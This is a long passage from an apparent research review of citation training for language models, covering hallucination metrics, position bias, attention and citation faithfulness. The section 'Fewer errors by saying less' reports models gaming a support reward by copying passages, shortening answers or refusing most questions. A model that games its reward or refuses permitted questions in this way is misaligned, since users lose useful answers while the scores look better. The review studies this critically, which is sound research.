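| Model | Hallucination rate at the start | After translation training | After English citation training | FactScore at the start | After translation training | After English citation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
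| Flan-T5-Base | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.106 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 7.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.073 | 0.106 | 0.085 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 1.1% | 1.1% | Empty replies | 0.127 | 0.123 | Empty replies |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 13.5% | 66.5% | 0.9% | 0.247 | 0.297 | 0.351 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.237 | 0.517 | 0.101 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 12.0% | 1.0% | 0.140 | 0.289 | 0.203 |

Flan-T5-XL recovered in the third stage, with a hallucination rate of 0.0% and a FactScore of 0.095. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing in any model.

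The hallucination rates and FactScores are hard to reconcile. If both measured support, a model with no unsupported claims should have a high FactScore, yet all three Flan-T5 models finish at about 0.1. Gemma's FactScore fell from 0.517 to 0.101 during citation training, while its hallucination rate reached zero. The classifier may be poor at judging conversational replies, especially in Hindi, so a low FactScore doesn't prove that most replies are unsupported. But even in English, Flan-T5-Base scored only 0.121 after citation training.

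Pandya defines the hallucination rate only as the "fraction of responses with unsupported claims" and says that the evaluation is automatic and based on entailment. The paper gives no formula or threshold. It is more specific about the "hallucination penalty" in the reinforcement learning stage, which applies when a reply cites a passage number that doesn't exist, such as "[4]" when there are only three passages. The reported rate may count the same thing. If so, a model could reach zero while making unsupported claims in every reply, as long as its citation numbers were valid.

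The reported rates of 0.000 fit this interpretation. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of well-supported replies would flag about 75 of the 7,500 test replies even if none contained an error, but a rate that rounds to 0.000 means that at most three were flagged. A count of invalid citation numbers would easily reach zero once a model had learned the citation format.

After the English training, LLaMA-3.2-1B's English replies had a hallucination rate of 0.0% and contained no citations. Pandya concludes that the model learned to avoid specific claims, and that reducing hallucination and learning to cite are therefore separate outcomes. But the English replies in the appendix, which come from the next stage of training, do make specific claims. In one, the model confirms a reservation with the reference number 1ZQDOZ1A, where the expected reply gives ENOALFAV. A measure of unsupported claims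 should catch an invented booking number, yet the reported English rate at that stage is still 0.0%. A count of invalid citation numbers would always be zero for a model that never cites.

Even with a clearer measure, the experiment couldn't show what citations contributed, because Pandya didn't train any dialogue model without them. Learning to hold this kind of conversation might reduce unsupported claims even without citations. The starting points also make some improvements look larger than they are. Flan-T5-Base began at 0.5%, or about 38 of 7,500 replies, and its replies shared almost no words with the reference replies. LLaMA's rate fell to 0.9%, but most of that drop reversed an increase from 13.5% to 66.5% during the translation stage.

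Pandya also tested whether a citation disappears when the cited passage is removed from the input. In Flan-T5-Base, the share of citations that disappeared rose from 65% before training to 89% after the third stage. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 77% to zero, although the model's citation F1 on the full test was 0.77. Mistral had apparently learned where to place citations without making them depend on the cited passage. Gemma's share also fell to zero, but that figure means little because it produced no citations on the examples in this test.

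Pandya acknowledges that the study relies entirely on automatic scores and calls for human evaluation.

### Fewer errors by saying less

A model can also reduce its unsupported statements by making fewer statements. Flan-T5-XL's empty replies are an extreme case, since they avoid false statements but are useless. Refusals, vague sentences and text copied from the passages can lower an error rate without making the model's own writing more reliable.

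Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured how readily models do this when their training rewards support. They used no citation training. Instead, the reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model judged the passages to support. A sentence copied from a passage almost always passes, which gives the model an incentive to copy. Let $s_a$ be the share of self-written sentences that pass, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that pass, and $\rho$ the proportion of sentences that are copied. The reward is then:

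$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one existing dataset, human annotators judged 12.2% of self-written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones to be unsupported. At those rates, a model that started copying half its sentences would raise its reward from about 0.88 to 0.93, even if the sentences it wrote itself were no better supported than before.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. They also tried two common safeguards, which penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour or for copying. DPO, the last method in the table, learns from pairs of answers in which one has better support. These are the results on ASQA:

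| Training | Supported sentences (%) | Words copied (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

Every method increased the share of supported sentences but made the answers less correct. Plain GRPO cut the answers to about a fifth of their length and filled them with copied text. Adding a copying penalty stopped the copying. Across all five test datasets, the model trained with that penalty had unsupported content in only 0.9% of the sentences it wrote itself, down from 4.7% before training, but it refused 80% of the questions.

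Training can reduce errors without these side effects. Pham and colleagues changed the reward to credit only supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added information beyond the question. They also scored each sentence separately, so that a poor sentence couldn't benefit from the good ones around it. Across four models and five datasets, the median reduction in the error rate of self-written sentences was 38%, and the median answer contained 46% more supported sentences of this kind. Human annotators checked Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 questions and found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. This is stronger evidence of a real reduction than any of the citation studies provides, but the training rewarded support directly.

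The new reward gives no credit for refusing, even when refusing is the right response. The trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer, and in those cases an AI judge preferred the original model's refusals. Pham and colleagues suggest adding an objective that rewards well-founded refusals, such as the one Song and colleagues developed for Trust-Align (2025). A study of such a method needs to report refusals separately from errors in the answers given, because a model that refuses more often could otherwise seem to have become better at answering.

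This problem could affect the other citation studies to different degrees. Shorter or emptier answers are an unlikely explanation for LongCite's results, because its scores rose on summaries, where the grading rewards comprehensiveness. Widespread refusals are unlikely in AGREE, because correctness barely changed, although its models may have left out extra details that the passages didn't support. It's impossible to tell whether XKD-Dial has this problem, because its measure is unclear.

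### Correlations between citing and hallucinating

Arafat (2025) studied how six language models answer questions about computer code and reports that the models that cited better tended to hallucinate less, with a correlation of −0.72 between citation and hallucination. None of the models received citation training in the study. They also differ in size, training data and how well they follow instructions, and any of these differences may explain why some models did better on both measures.

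The two measures are not independent either, because Arafat defines hallucination as plausible but incorrect citations to source code. A model that follows the citation instructions well will almost automatically hallucinate less by this definition. The system's "zero hallucinations" come from software that checks whether each cited range of lines overlaps with the retrieved code. This catches invented files and impossible line numbers, but it doesn't test whether the lines support the explanation.

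Six models are also too few to establish a correlation of this size. The usual test gives:

$$|t| = \frac{|r|\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{0.72 \times 2}{\sqrt{1-0.72^2}} \approx 2.07$$

If citation and hallucination were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 11% of the time with six models. Arafat reports 0.8%, which doesn't match a calculation from six data points.

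Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *LongFaith*, where the models that cited passages more accurately also answered more questions correctly. But their comparison includes versions of one model trained on different amounts of data, from 1,000 to 8,000 examples, and more data could improve both abilities without either one improving the other.

Models that give fewer references can also invent a smaller share of them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested how often ten models invented academic references. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the lowest rates, at 11.4% and 23.3%. Each gave fewer than 3,600 references, while the other eight models gave between 5,393 and 9,117 in response to the same prompts. The GPT-5 models may have left out references that were less certain, or they may have recalled the literature more accurately. All the models cited from memory, with no supplied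 text.

### Evidence from larger models

The comparisons with a plain-answer control, including LongCite, all use open models with eight or nine billion parameters, so they don't show what citation training would do for a large frontier model in 2026. Ye and colleagues trained a commercial model, text-bison, but they compared it only with prompting, and it dates from 2023.

Newer models may have less room to improve. Pham and colleagues found that, before any extra training, 18% of the sentences Llama-3.1-8B wrote itself were unsupported, compared with 5% for the more recent Qwen3.5-9B. A gain measured on the older model may therefore overstate what the same training would achieve on a current one.

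*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested how citations in a user's prompt affect seven models, including versions of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Attaching a citation to a claim raised the average hallucination rate, whether the citation was real or invented. For some kinds of claims, invented citations lowered the rate in a few models, apparently by making them more likely to question the claim. Because the prompt supplied the citations, the results don't show what happens when a model is trained to cite its own sources.

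The table lists the main studies, starting with those that have a plain-answer control:

| Study | Models | Compared with | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (LongCite) | Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B | Same answers without citations | Correctness up 4.1 and 4.8 points | No count of unsupported statements |
| Yu and colleagues (C2-Cite) | Llama-3-8B | Training without citations | Correctness lower with citations | Support not scored for the plain model |
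| Yang and colleagues (LongFaith) | Llama-3.1-8B | Separately written reasoning without citations | Exact match up 1.9 points on average | Gain could be chance; no count of unsupported statements |
| Ye and colleagues (AGREE) | text-bison, Llama-2-13B | Same models, prompted to cite | Citation recall up from 33 to 57 and from 28 to 43 | Training answers also selected for support |
| Huang and colleagues (FRONT), tested by Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Same model, prompted to cite | Citation F1 up from 35.3 to 50.3; correctness down from 22.1 to 20.7 | No plain-answer control |
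| Pandya (XKD-Dial) | Six open models, up to 7B | Same models before training | Final hallucination rates of 0.0% to 1.4% | Unclear what the rate counts |
| Pham and colleagues | Four open models, 3B to 9B | Same models before training | Median 38% fewer errors in self-written sentences | Rewards support, with no citation training |
| Arafat | Six open models | Each other | Correlation of −0.72 | No training; hallucination defined through citations |

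## Does citation training make a model use a long context more evenly?

In LongCite, Zhang and colleagues also claim that citation training makes a model use a long context more evenly, while a model trained on plain answers relies too much on the opening part. They base this on reading pairs of summaries. Other researchers usually test for uneven use by moving the evidence to different places in the context and checking whether the answers get worse.

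### Position bias in older and newer models

Position bias is a model's tendency to use information more or less depending on where it is in the context. Liu, Lin and colleagues made it widely known with *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position from first to last. Models did best when it was near the beginning or end, so a graph of accuracy against position looks like a U. For GPT-3.5, accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

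Language models may use a long context unevenly partly because of the transformer, the type of network behind most of them. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that tokens at the two ends of the context have more influence on the output than those in the middle, even before training begins. In a test over the first 100 training steps, the gap in influence between the middle and the end widened.

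The U shape isn't universal. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that some models favour the beginning of the context and others the end, and that the pattern changes with the task and the length of the context. The bias can also have little effect in practical search systems, because misleading passages gain as much from a favoured position as useful ones do.

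Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document test with newer models. They placed the document with the answer in five positions, using 500 questions in each language, and took the difference between the best and worst positions:

$$\Delta = \max_k A_k - \min_k A_k$$

Here $A_k$ is the percentage of exactly correct answers when the evidence is in position $k$. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

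| Model, without extended reasoning | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The smallest gaps may be noise. Suppose that moving the evidence changes the mark on one question in ten, but no position is better than another. With 500 questions and five positions, the gap between the best and worst positions would still average about 2.3 points. The test is also fairly easy because Li and colleagues picked the other 19 documents at random, whereas the 2023 test used search results related to the question.

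Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from LongCite's, ran a harder test in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, with less reassuring results. They surrounded a school mathematics problem with other text and moved the problem from the end of the context to the middle. Four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, lost between 16 and 56 points when the other text consisted of unanswered problems. When the surrounding problems had worked solutions, three of the four models stayed within four points of their scores with the problem at the end, even with 64,000 tokens of context.

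That experiment changes the position of the task itself, so the model has to work out which of many problems to solve. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the losses may partly reflect confusion between similar questions. Among the five older models they tested first, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the task was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Each condition also had only 50 problems, so the margin of error is up to 14 points either way. But Qwen2.5-7B, the model closest in size to those in LongCite, lost 30 points at 64,000 tokens even when the surrounding text was ordinary news and encyclopedia prose.

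### Coverage, accuracy by position and attention

"Even use" of a context can mean three different things. One is coverage, or how widely an answer draws on the document. Suppose a document is cut into $m$ equal parts, and $u_k$ is 1 if at least one statement in the answer draws on part $k$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} u_k$$

A summary that uses seven of ten parts has a coverage of 0.7. Whether this is good depends on the request. In the harbour example, sentence 14 alone gives the lighthouse's opening date, so the ideal answer to a question about that date has a coverage of 0.1. Even a summary may not need every part, because some parts matter more than others.

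Li and colleagues measured accuracy by position, which shows whether a model can find the same piece of evidence wherever it appears in the context. A model can do this perfectly and still write narrow summaries if it settles on the first few points that seem important. A small $\Delta$ also doesn't mean that a model is good, since a model that answers 20% of questions correctly at every position has a $\Delta$ of zero.

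A model can also be accurate in the middle of a context without having a good grasp of it. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long-context reading, most models did worst in the middle when they had to recover a word or a paragraph, but best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence. The researchers attribute that peak to shallow clues, such as words shared with neighbouring sentences. Conversely, *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns against assuming that a model makes no use of the middle because it does worse there, an assumption some people have used to justify cutting out the middle of a long context.

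The third meaning concerns attention weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how much information flows from each earlier token to the current one. Researchers can read these weights from open models, but the weights are harder to interpret than the model's answers.

### Why uniform attention would be harmful

An attention head, one of many in each layer of a transformer, compares the current token with every token before it. The comparison gives each earlier token $j$ a score $s_j$. The head turns the scores into weights $a_j$ that add up to 1, and uses them to mix the vectors $v_j$, which hold information from the earlier tokens:

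$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The output $o$ then feeds into the rest of the network. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat each of the 600 sentences in the harbour history as one token and assume that a single head has to fetch the opening date from sentence 14. With uniform attention, every sentence gets a weight of 1/600, or 0.17%, so irrelevant sentences make up 99.83% of the mixture. If 60 sentences mention a year, the 1871 in sentence 14 has no more influence than the year in any of the other 59. A useful head would instead put most of its weight, perhaps 90%, on sentence 14.

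Giving one sentence most of the weight gets harder as the context grows. If the other 599 sentences all have the same score, sentence 14 must score $\ln(9 \times 599)$, or about 8.6, higher than each of them to receive 90% of the weight. With only 20 sentences in total, a lead of about 5.1 would be enough.

Attention can be concentrated at each step and still spread out over a whole answer. The model should draw on sentence 14 when it writes about the opening, and on sentences 402 and 403 when it writes about the closure. A good summary would draw on many such places, so its attention weights might look fairly even when averaged over the whole summary. But a head that gave every sentence the same weight at every step would be useless, and it would produce a similar average.

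### Why attention need not show what caused an answer

A large attention weight doesn't always mean a large effect. Models often put much of their attention on the first few tokens of a context, even when those tokens have no important meaning. Researchers reported these "attention sinks" in 2024, and *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) links them to position bias. A token's effect depends on its weight multiplied by its value vector. If each vector were a single number, an opening token with a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.01 would contribute 0.007. An evidence token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 would contribute 0.5, about 70 times as much, with one-seventh of the attention.

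Information also moves between tokens from layer to layer. By the middle of the network, the vector for a sentence's last token may hold facts from the start of the sentence or from an earlier paragraph. Attention to that token then passes on information from the earlier text. A statement may also rest partly on facts stored in the model's weights, which a map of attention to the context doesn't show.

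Part of the attention a passage gets depends only on its position. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes a 2024 method that measures this part by moving the same dummy passage through each of about 20 positions and recording how much attention it gets. Because the passage never changes, any difference must come from its position. The method then uses this baseline to correct the model's attention. Without this baseline, high attention to the opening of a document might be weak evidence of which facts the model used. A more direct test is to remove a passage and see whether the answer changes.

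### Thirteen of twenty summaries

Zhang and colleagues read answers by LongCite-9B and its control, LongSFT-9B, and looked at how much of the context the answers covered. They did not measure attention or accuracy by position. They report that the control tends to focus on the beginning of the context and to use the rest only roughly or ignore it, which they saw in 13 of 20 sampled summaries from GovReport, a set of government reports. They suggest that LongCite can use the citation numbers already in an answer to track which parts of the context it has covered.

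Thirteen of 20 is 65%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Zhang and colleagues don't give the same count for LongCite-9B, so the size of the difference is unknown. They also don't define how narrow a summary had to be to count, or say whether the readers knew which model had written it. A reader who expects one model to favour the beginning may judge its summaries more harshly.

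The control, LongSFT-9B, also summarises much worse than the ordinary chat model built on the same base, so its narrow summaries may reflect one poor training run more than a general effect of training on plain answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report this count for the 8B pair.

Their explanation could be tested on LongCite-9B's 200 GovReport summaries, because 31 of them had no citations. If citation numbers help the model keep track of what it has covered, those 31 should draw on less of the document than the other 169. Zhang and colleagues mention them only to explain a low citation score. Forcing the model to begin with its statement marker raised citation F1 on GovReport from 68.2 to 80.7, but they don't report how this affected the content.

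One of the two printed pairs, on a report about US Agency for International Development assistance to the Palestinians, fits their description well. The plain summary ends with the total spending figures. LongCite-9B also gives these figures, citing sentence 8 of the document, then covers the checks on creditors, weaknesses in financial systems and audit results, with citations up to sentence 70. It also divides the $544 million total into project assistance and debt relief for each of two years, and the four amounts add up to that figure.

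### The Homeland Security summaries

The other printed pair is less clear. It is the one in which LongCite-9B's figures for purchasing programmes at the US Department of Homeland Security don't add up. The original report is *Homeland Security Acquisitions* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. It settles the matter:

| | GAO's report | Plain summary | Cited summary |
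|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes reviewed | 28 | Not given | 28 |
| Programmes too new to assess | 4 | Not given | Not given |
| Programmes assessed | 24 | 24 | Not given |
| On track | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Not on track | 14 | 14 | "The remaining 14" |

The plain summary is right. GAO left out four programmes because they didn't yet have approved cost and schedule goals. According to its one-page summary, ten of the other 24 were on track, six had delays, two had cost increases and six had both. LongCite-9B combined the total for all 28 programmes with the results for the 24 that were assessed. Its 28, 10 and 14 all appear in the original, but the 10 and 14 add up to 24, not 28.

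LongCite-9B cited sentences 89 to 97 for this claim. A judge that checks whether each number appears in the cited text could easily accept the claim, because the error is in how the summary combines the numbers. A reader who follows the citation is more likely to notice the error.

The cited summary also departs from its source in saying that the "most common" reasons for delays were new requirements, technical challenges and external factors such as staffing shortages or funding cuts. GAO presents these three kinds of reason as examples and doesn't rank them. In that passage, it gives two cases of external factors, neither of which is a funding cut: staff sent to help after the 2017 hurricanes, and an instruction to prepare a wider border plan that delayed a helicopter programme.

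As a summary, though, LongCite-9B's answer is more useful. It explains why programmes fell behind, describes GAO's two recommendations and adds that the department agreed with them. LongSFT-9B's answer mentions two recommendations but doesn't describe them. About three-quarters of its text follows the background section on pages 5 and 6 of the original almost word for word. It then jumps to the main finding on page 16 and the recommendations on page 36, so it does use some material from after the opening.

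LongCite-9B's coverage is also uneven. Its citations run from sentence 89 to sentence 261. Omitting the earlier sentences is sensible for this report, because its early pages mostly describe procedures. The cited summary is about a fifth longer than the plain one, which gives it more room for detail, but the difference in content is larger than the difference in length would suggest. This pair therefore supports the claim that citation training can produce a more comprehensive summary, but also shows that wider coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy.

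### Moving the evidence after citation training

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of position effects after citation training in *LongCrafter*. They had a large model, GLM-5, write 2,000 training examples for 32 kinds of task. For each example, GLM-5 first collected passages from the context and recorded how they depended on one another, for example as cause and effect. It then wrote a question that required these passages, and a step-by-step answer. Each step finds the evidence and quotes it word for word, and the final answer is then drawn from the quotations, which is the reverse of LongCite's order.

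Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on these examples. For comparison, they trained the same models on 2,000 examples from each of four earlier datasets. They then placed the relevant document in position 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 among 20 documents and measured retrieval accuracy. The LongCrafter models were almost perfect in every position. The others became less accurate as the relevant document moved later, falling to about 71% for LongFaith on Llama and 40% for LongReward on Qwen.

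One of the comparison models was also trained on cited answers, from LongFaith, Yang and colleagues' dataset of cited reasoning. The Llama version's performance still dropped clearly at later positions. The other three datasets, LongAlign, LongReward and LongMagpie, use ordinary answers.

The datasets differ in other ways that could matter. LongFaith's inputs average about 2,700 tokens and LongCrafter's about 10,300, so models trained on LongFaith got less practice with distant evidence. Length can't be the whole explanation, because LongReward's inputs average about 22,700 tokens and training on it still led to the 40% score. LongCrafter also has more varied tasks and was built to make models combine evidence from several places. Its quoting format also helps in a test of finding the right document, because each step of its answers teaches that skill.

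In these tests, the comparison models did worse as the evidence moved towards the end, instead of recovering there as in a U-shaped pattern. In 2024, Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych also found that answers often got worse when the evidence came later, on six sets of questions about long documents, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues report. Both findings fit the preference for the beginning that Zhang's LongCite team described in plain summaries. They show that this preference occurs, but not that plain answers cause it, because LongFaith's cited answers didn't prevent it.

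Yuan and colleagues also measured attention to the evidence. Take one attention head, and let $w_t$ be the total weight that it gives to the evidence when the model writes token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens. The evidence attention mass is the average of these weights:

$$\text{evidence attention mass} = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_T}{T}$$

The mass is the average share of attention that an answer's tokens have on the evidence. If an answer has three tokens, with shares of 10%, 40% and 10%, the mass is 20%. Yuan and colleagues averaged this over all layers, heads and test examples. The LongCrafter models had the highest mass at every position, including position 20, where the other models had their lowest.

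This measures attention to the right document, so it is more informative than testing whether attention is uniform. But the quoting format could raise that attention without any improvement in reasoning, because a model has to attend to a sentence while copying it. Suppose each of these models puts 30% of its attention on the evidence while quoting and 5% while writing in its own words. An answer that is half quotation would average 17.5%, and an answer with no quotations 5%, even if both models had found the evidence equally well. Comparing only the tokens of the final answer would avoid this problem.

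Yuan and colleagues did train versions of their models without citations, which gives another comparison of the kind made in LongCite. They report average scores on three sets of tests:

| Base model | Training | LongBench | LongBench v2 | LooGLE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | With citations | 62.8 | 29.2 | 43.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without citations | 60.3 | 22.4 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
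| Llama-3.1-8B | With citations | 63.4 | 27.2 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Without citations | 62.1 | 21.8 | 41.0 | 41.6 |

The gains of 5.3 and 4.1 points are about as large as those in LongCite. But if the plain versions also lost the reasoning steps that locate the evidence, the gains would reflect those steps as well as the citations. The LongBench v2 scores need particular caution because both plain versions scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. One possible explanation is that answers were in a form the scoring couldn't use. Removing the stage that maps how passages depend on one another lowered the averages much more, by 12.6 and 11.9 points.

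The table shows correctness, not how evenly the models use their context. Yuan and colleagues give position and attention results for the full LongCrafter models but not for the versions without citations. The full models' near-perfect scores across positions could therefore come from the citations, from questions designed to need scattered evidence, or from both.

### Attention between the sentences of an answer

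In C²-Cite, Yu and colleagues mapped last-layer attention in an ordinary model and in one trained by their method as each wrote an answer. Sentences that followed a citation attended much more to the previous sentence in the trained model than in the ordinary one, where they attended to it little. The maps cover only tokens within the answer, so they don't show whether the trained model attended to more of the source documents, or to documents in different positions.

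The method also trains the model toward something close to this pattern. Yu and colleagues add a loss that ties later sentences to earlier citations, and in it they set a total attention score of 0.3 for the earlier markers, with nearer markers getting a larger share. Stronger links across a citation are therefore partly a sign that this extra training worked. Ordinary fine-tuning on cited answers, as in LongCite, doesn't include this loss.

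The links do seem to improve the answers. When Yu and colleagues switched off the extra loss, citation F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3 to 70.4 and correctness from 48.8 to 46.3. Each marker in C²-Cite contains an average of the tokens in the passage it cites, so a later sentence that attends to the marker could indirectly pick up some of the passage's content. But averaging a whole passage blurs its details, and the maps don't measure how much of the content reaches the answer.

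### Reducing position bias without citations

The most obvious way to train a model to find evidence anywhere in its context is to vary where the evidence appears. An, Ma and colleagues did this in 2024 to train FILM-7B, a version of the open model Mistral-7B. They put short segments of about 128 tokens into contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and asked questions that needed one or more of these segments. A model that relied on the opening of the context would often fail on these examples. FILM-7B could retrieve information reliably from different parts of a 32,000-token context, although its training answers had no citations.

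In *Never Lost in the Middle* (2024), He, Pan and colleagues trained a model on question-answering examples that varied the positions of the relevant documents. They also taught the model to repeat the question, list the numbers of the relevant documents, and then answer. The list is much like a set of citations, except that it comes before the answer and can guide all of it. Any improvement could come from the varied positions, the list or repeating the question, so the paper isn't clean evidence about the effect of training without citations.

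BABILong, also from 2024, scatters the facts of simple reasoning puzzles through the text of books. The version that *Distractor-Aware Truncation* describes has contexts of up to a million tokens. Small models fine-tuned on such puzzles can handle very long inputs. But the puzzles use a few fixed kinds of sentence that look quite different from the surrounding prose, so a model could learn to spot them without getting better at reading a government report. Position is also secondary in BABILong, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues note, and the benchmark mainly tests how accuracy changes with length.

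Pos2Distill (2025), a more recent method, trains a model to respond to evidence in an unfavourable position as it does when the same evidence is in a favourable one. This targets the position bias directly and again requires no citations.

Models can also come to use a long context more evenly without any training aimed at position. Li and colleagues found that two DeepSeek models gave more uniform results across the 20 documents when they reasoned at length before answering. They examined 65 questions on which reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of these, and in 18 it had named supporting documents but missed the most relevant one. Citation training might fix cases like those 18, since it teaches a model to pick out the right passage. Extended reasoning is slower and more expensive, but it lets the model look for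 evidence before making a statement, whereas LongCite's format has the model write the statement first.

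## Does a citation show which passage the model used?

A citation can point to a passage that supports a statement even if the model would have written the same statement without it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany and supplies a page that names it, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the page. Both the answer and the citation are correct, but most models could have answered from their weights alone, and the reply doesn't show whether the page affected the answer.

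### Correct citations and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to separate two properties of a citation in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from passages that a search has found. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement. It is faithful if it is correct and the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. Sometimes a model produces a statement without relying on a passage and then cites one that agrees with it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

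A post-rationalized citation can also be wrong. If the context includes a second page about Berlin's nightlife, a model that just looks for the word "Berlin" may cite that page for a claim about the capital.

LongCite puts each citation after its statement, so the model could write a statement first and then pick a passage to support it (post-rationalization). The citations could still be faithful, since the model has the whole document in context as it writes and may well rely on the sentences it later cites.

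### Copying words into the wrong passage

If a model cites a passage because it used that passage, then adding irrelevant text to another passage shouldn't change the citation when the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents and cite them. They gave it 1,444 real user questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. From each answer they took a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They added the phrase to the end of a different passage and asked the question again.

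When they added the phrase to a random passage, the original phrase reappeared in 936 new answers, and Command R+ cited that passage in 116 of them, or 12%. The rate was 57% for passages that the model had rated as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The original phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that models post-rationalize up to 57% of citations, which is a stronger conclusion than their test supports. The test shows that a few copied words can get a passage cited, so Command R+ seems to choose its citations partly by matching words. The test doesn't show where the answer came from, because the passage that the model first cited was still in the context. The model may have relied on that passage both times and changed only the citation. Some of the relevant passages may also have supported the phrase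 before anyone added it.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found a similar shortcut in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Van Dort and Heuss gave the model a simple question with either a relevant or an irrelevant one-sentence document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model can decide whether to cite in parallel with answering, rather than as a result of it. They traced this mechanism only on single-fact questions with one sentence pattern, so citation might work differently in a long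 summary.

### Removing the cited passage

Context ablation tests the link between a passage and a statement more directly. Researchers delete part of the context, keep the model's statement unchanged, and recalculate how probable the statement is. Pandya's removal test for XKD-Dial instead checked whether the citation disappeared, but a model could drop the citation and still make the same claim.

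In SelfCite, Chuang and colleagues calculate the probability of a statement in three contexts. Let $r$ be the statement, $C$ the full context and $E$ the cited sentences, so that $C \setminus E$ is the context without them. The question and the earlier part of the answer stay in place each time. The probability drop measures whether the model needs the cited sentences:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

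The probability hold measures whether those sentences are enough by themselves:

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The reward is the sum of the two. The score for the full context appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Here is a made-up example, with natural logarithms:

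| Context | Log-probability of the statement |
|---|---|
| Full context | −10 |
| Without the cited sentences | −18 |
| Only the cited sentences | −11 |

The drop is $-10 - (-18) = 8$, so deleting the cited sentences makes the statement about 3,000 times less likely. The hold is $-11 - (-10) = -1$, so given only the cited sentences, the statement is still 37% as likely as with the whole document. The reward is $8 - 1 = 7$, a strong sign that the statement depends on these sentences.

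In the Berlin example, by contrast, the log-probabilities might be −0.5 with the full context, −0.7 without the cited page and −0.6 with only that page. The drop is then 0.2, the hold −0.1 and the reward 0.1. The page supports the answer but hardly affects how likely the model is to give it.

However, a small drop doesn't prove that a statement came from memory. Suppose the history of the harbour gives the lighthouse's opening date in sentences 14 and 250. If the model relied on sentence 14 and researchers delete it, the statement stays about as likely, because the model can still get the date from sentence 250. Deleting the whole document would show whether the model could have given the date from its weights. Even if it could, it may still have taken the date from the document.

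### Training on the removal test

Chuang and colleagues used this reward to improve LongCite-8B's citations. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations, about five of them distinct on average, and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5 without changing the statements.

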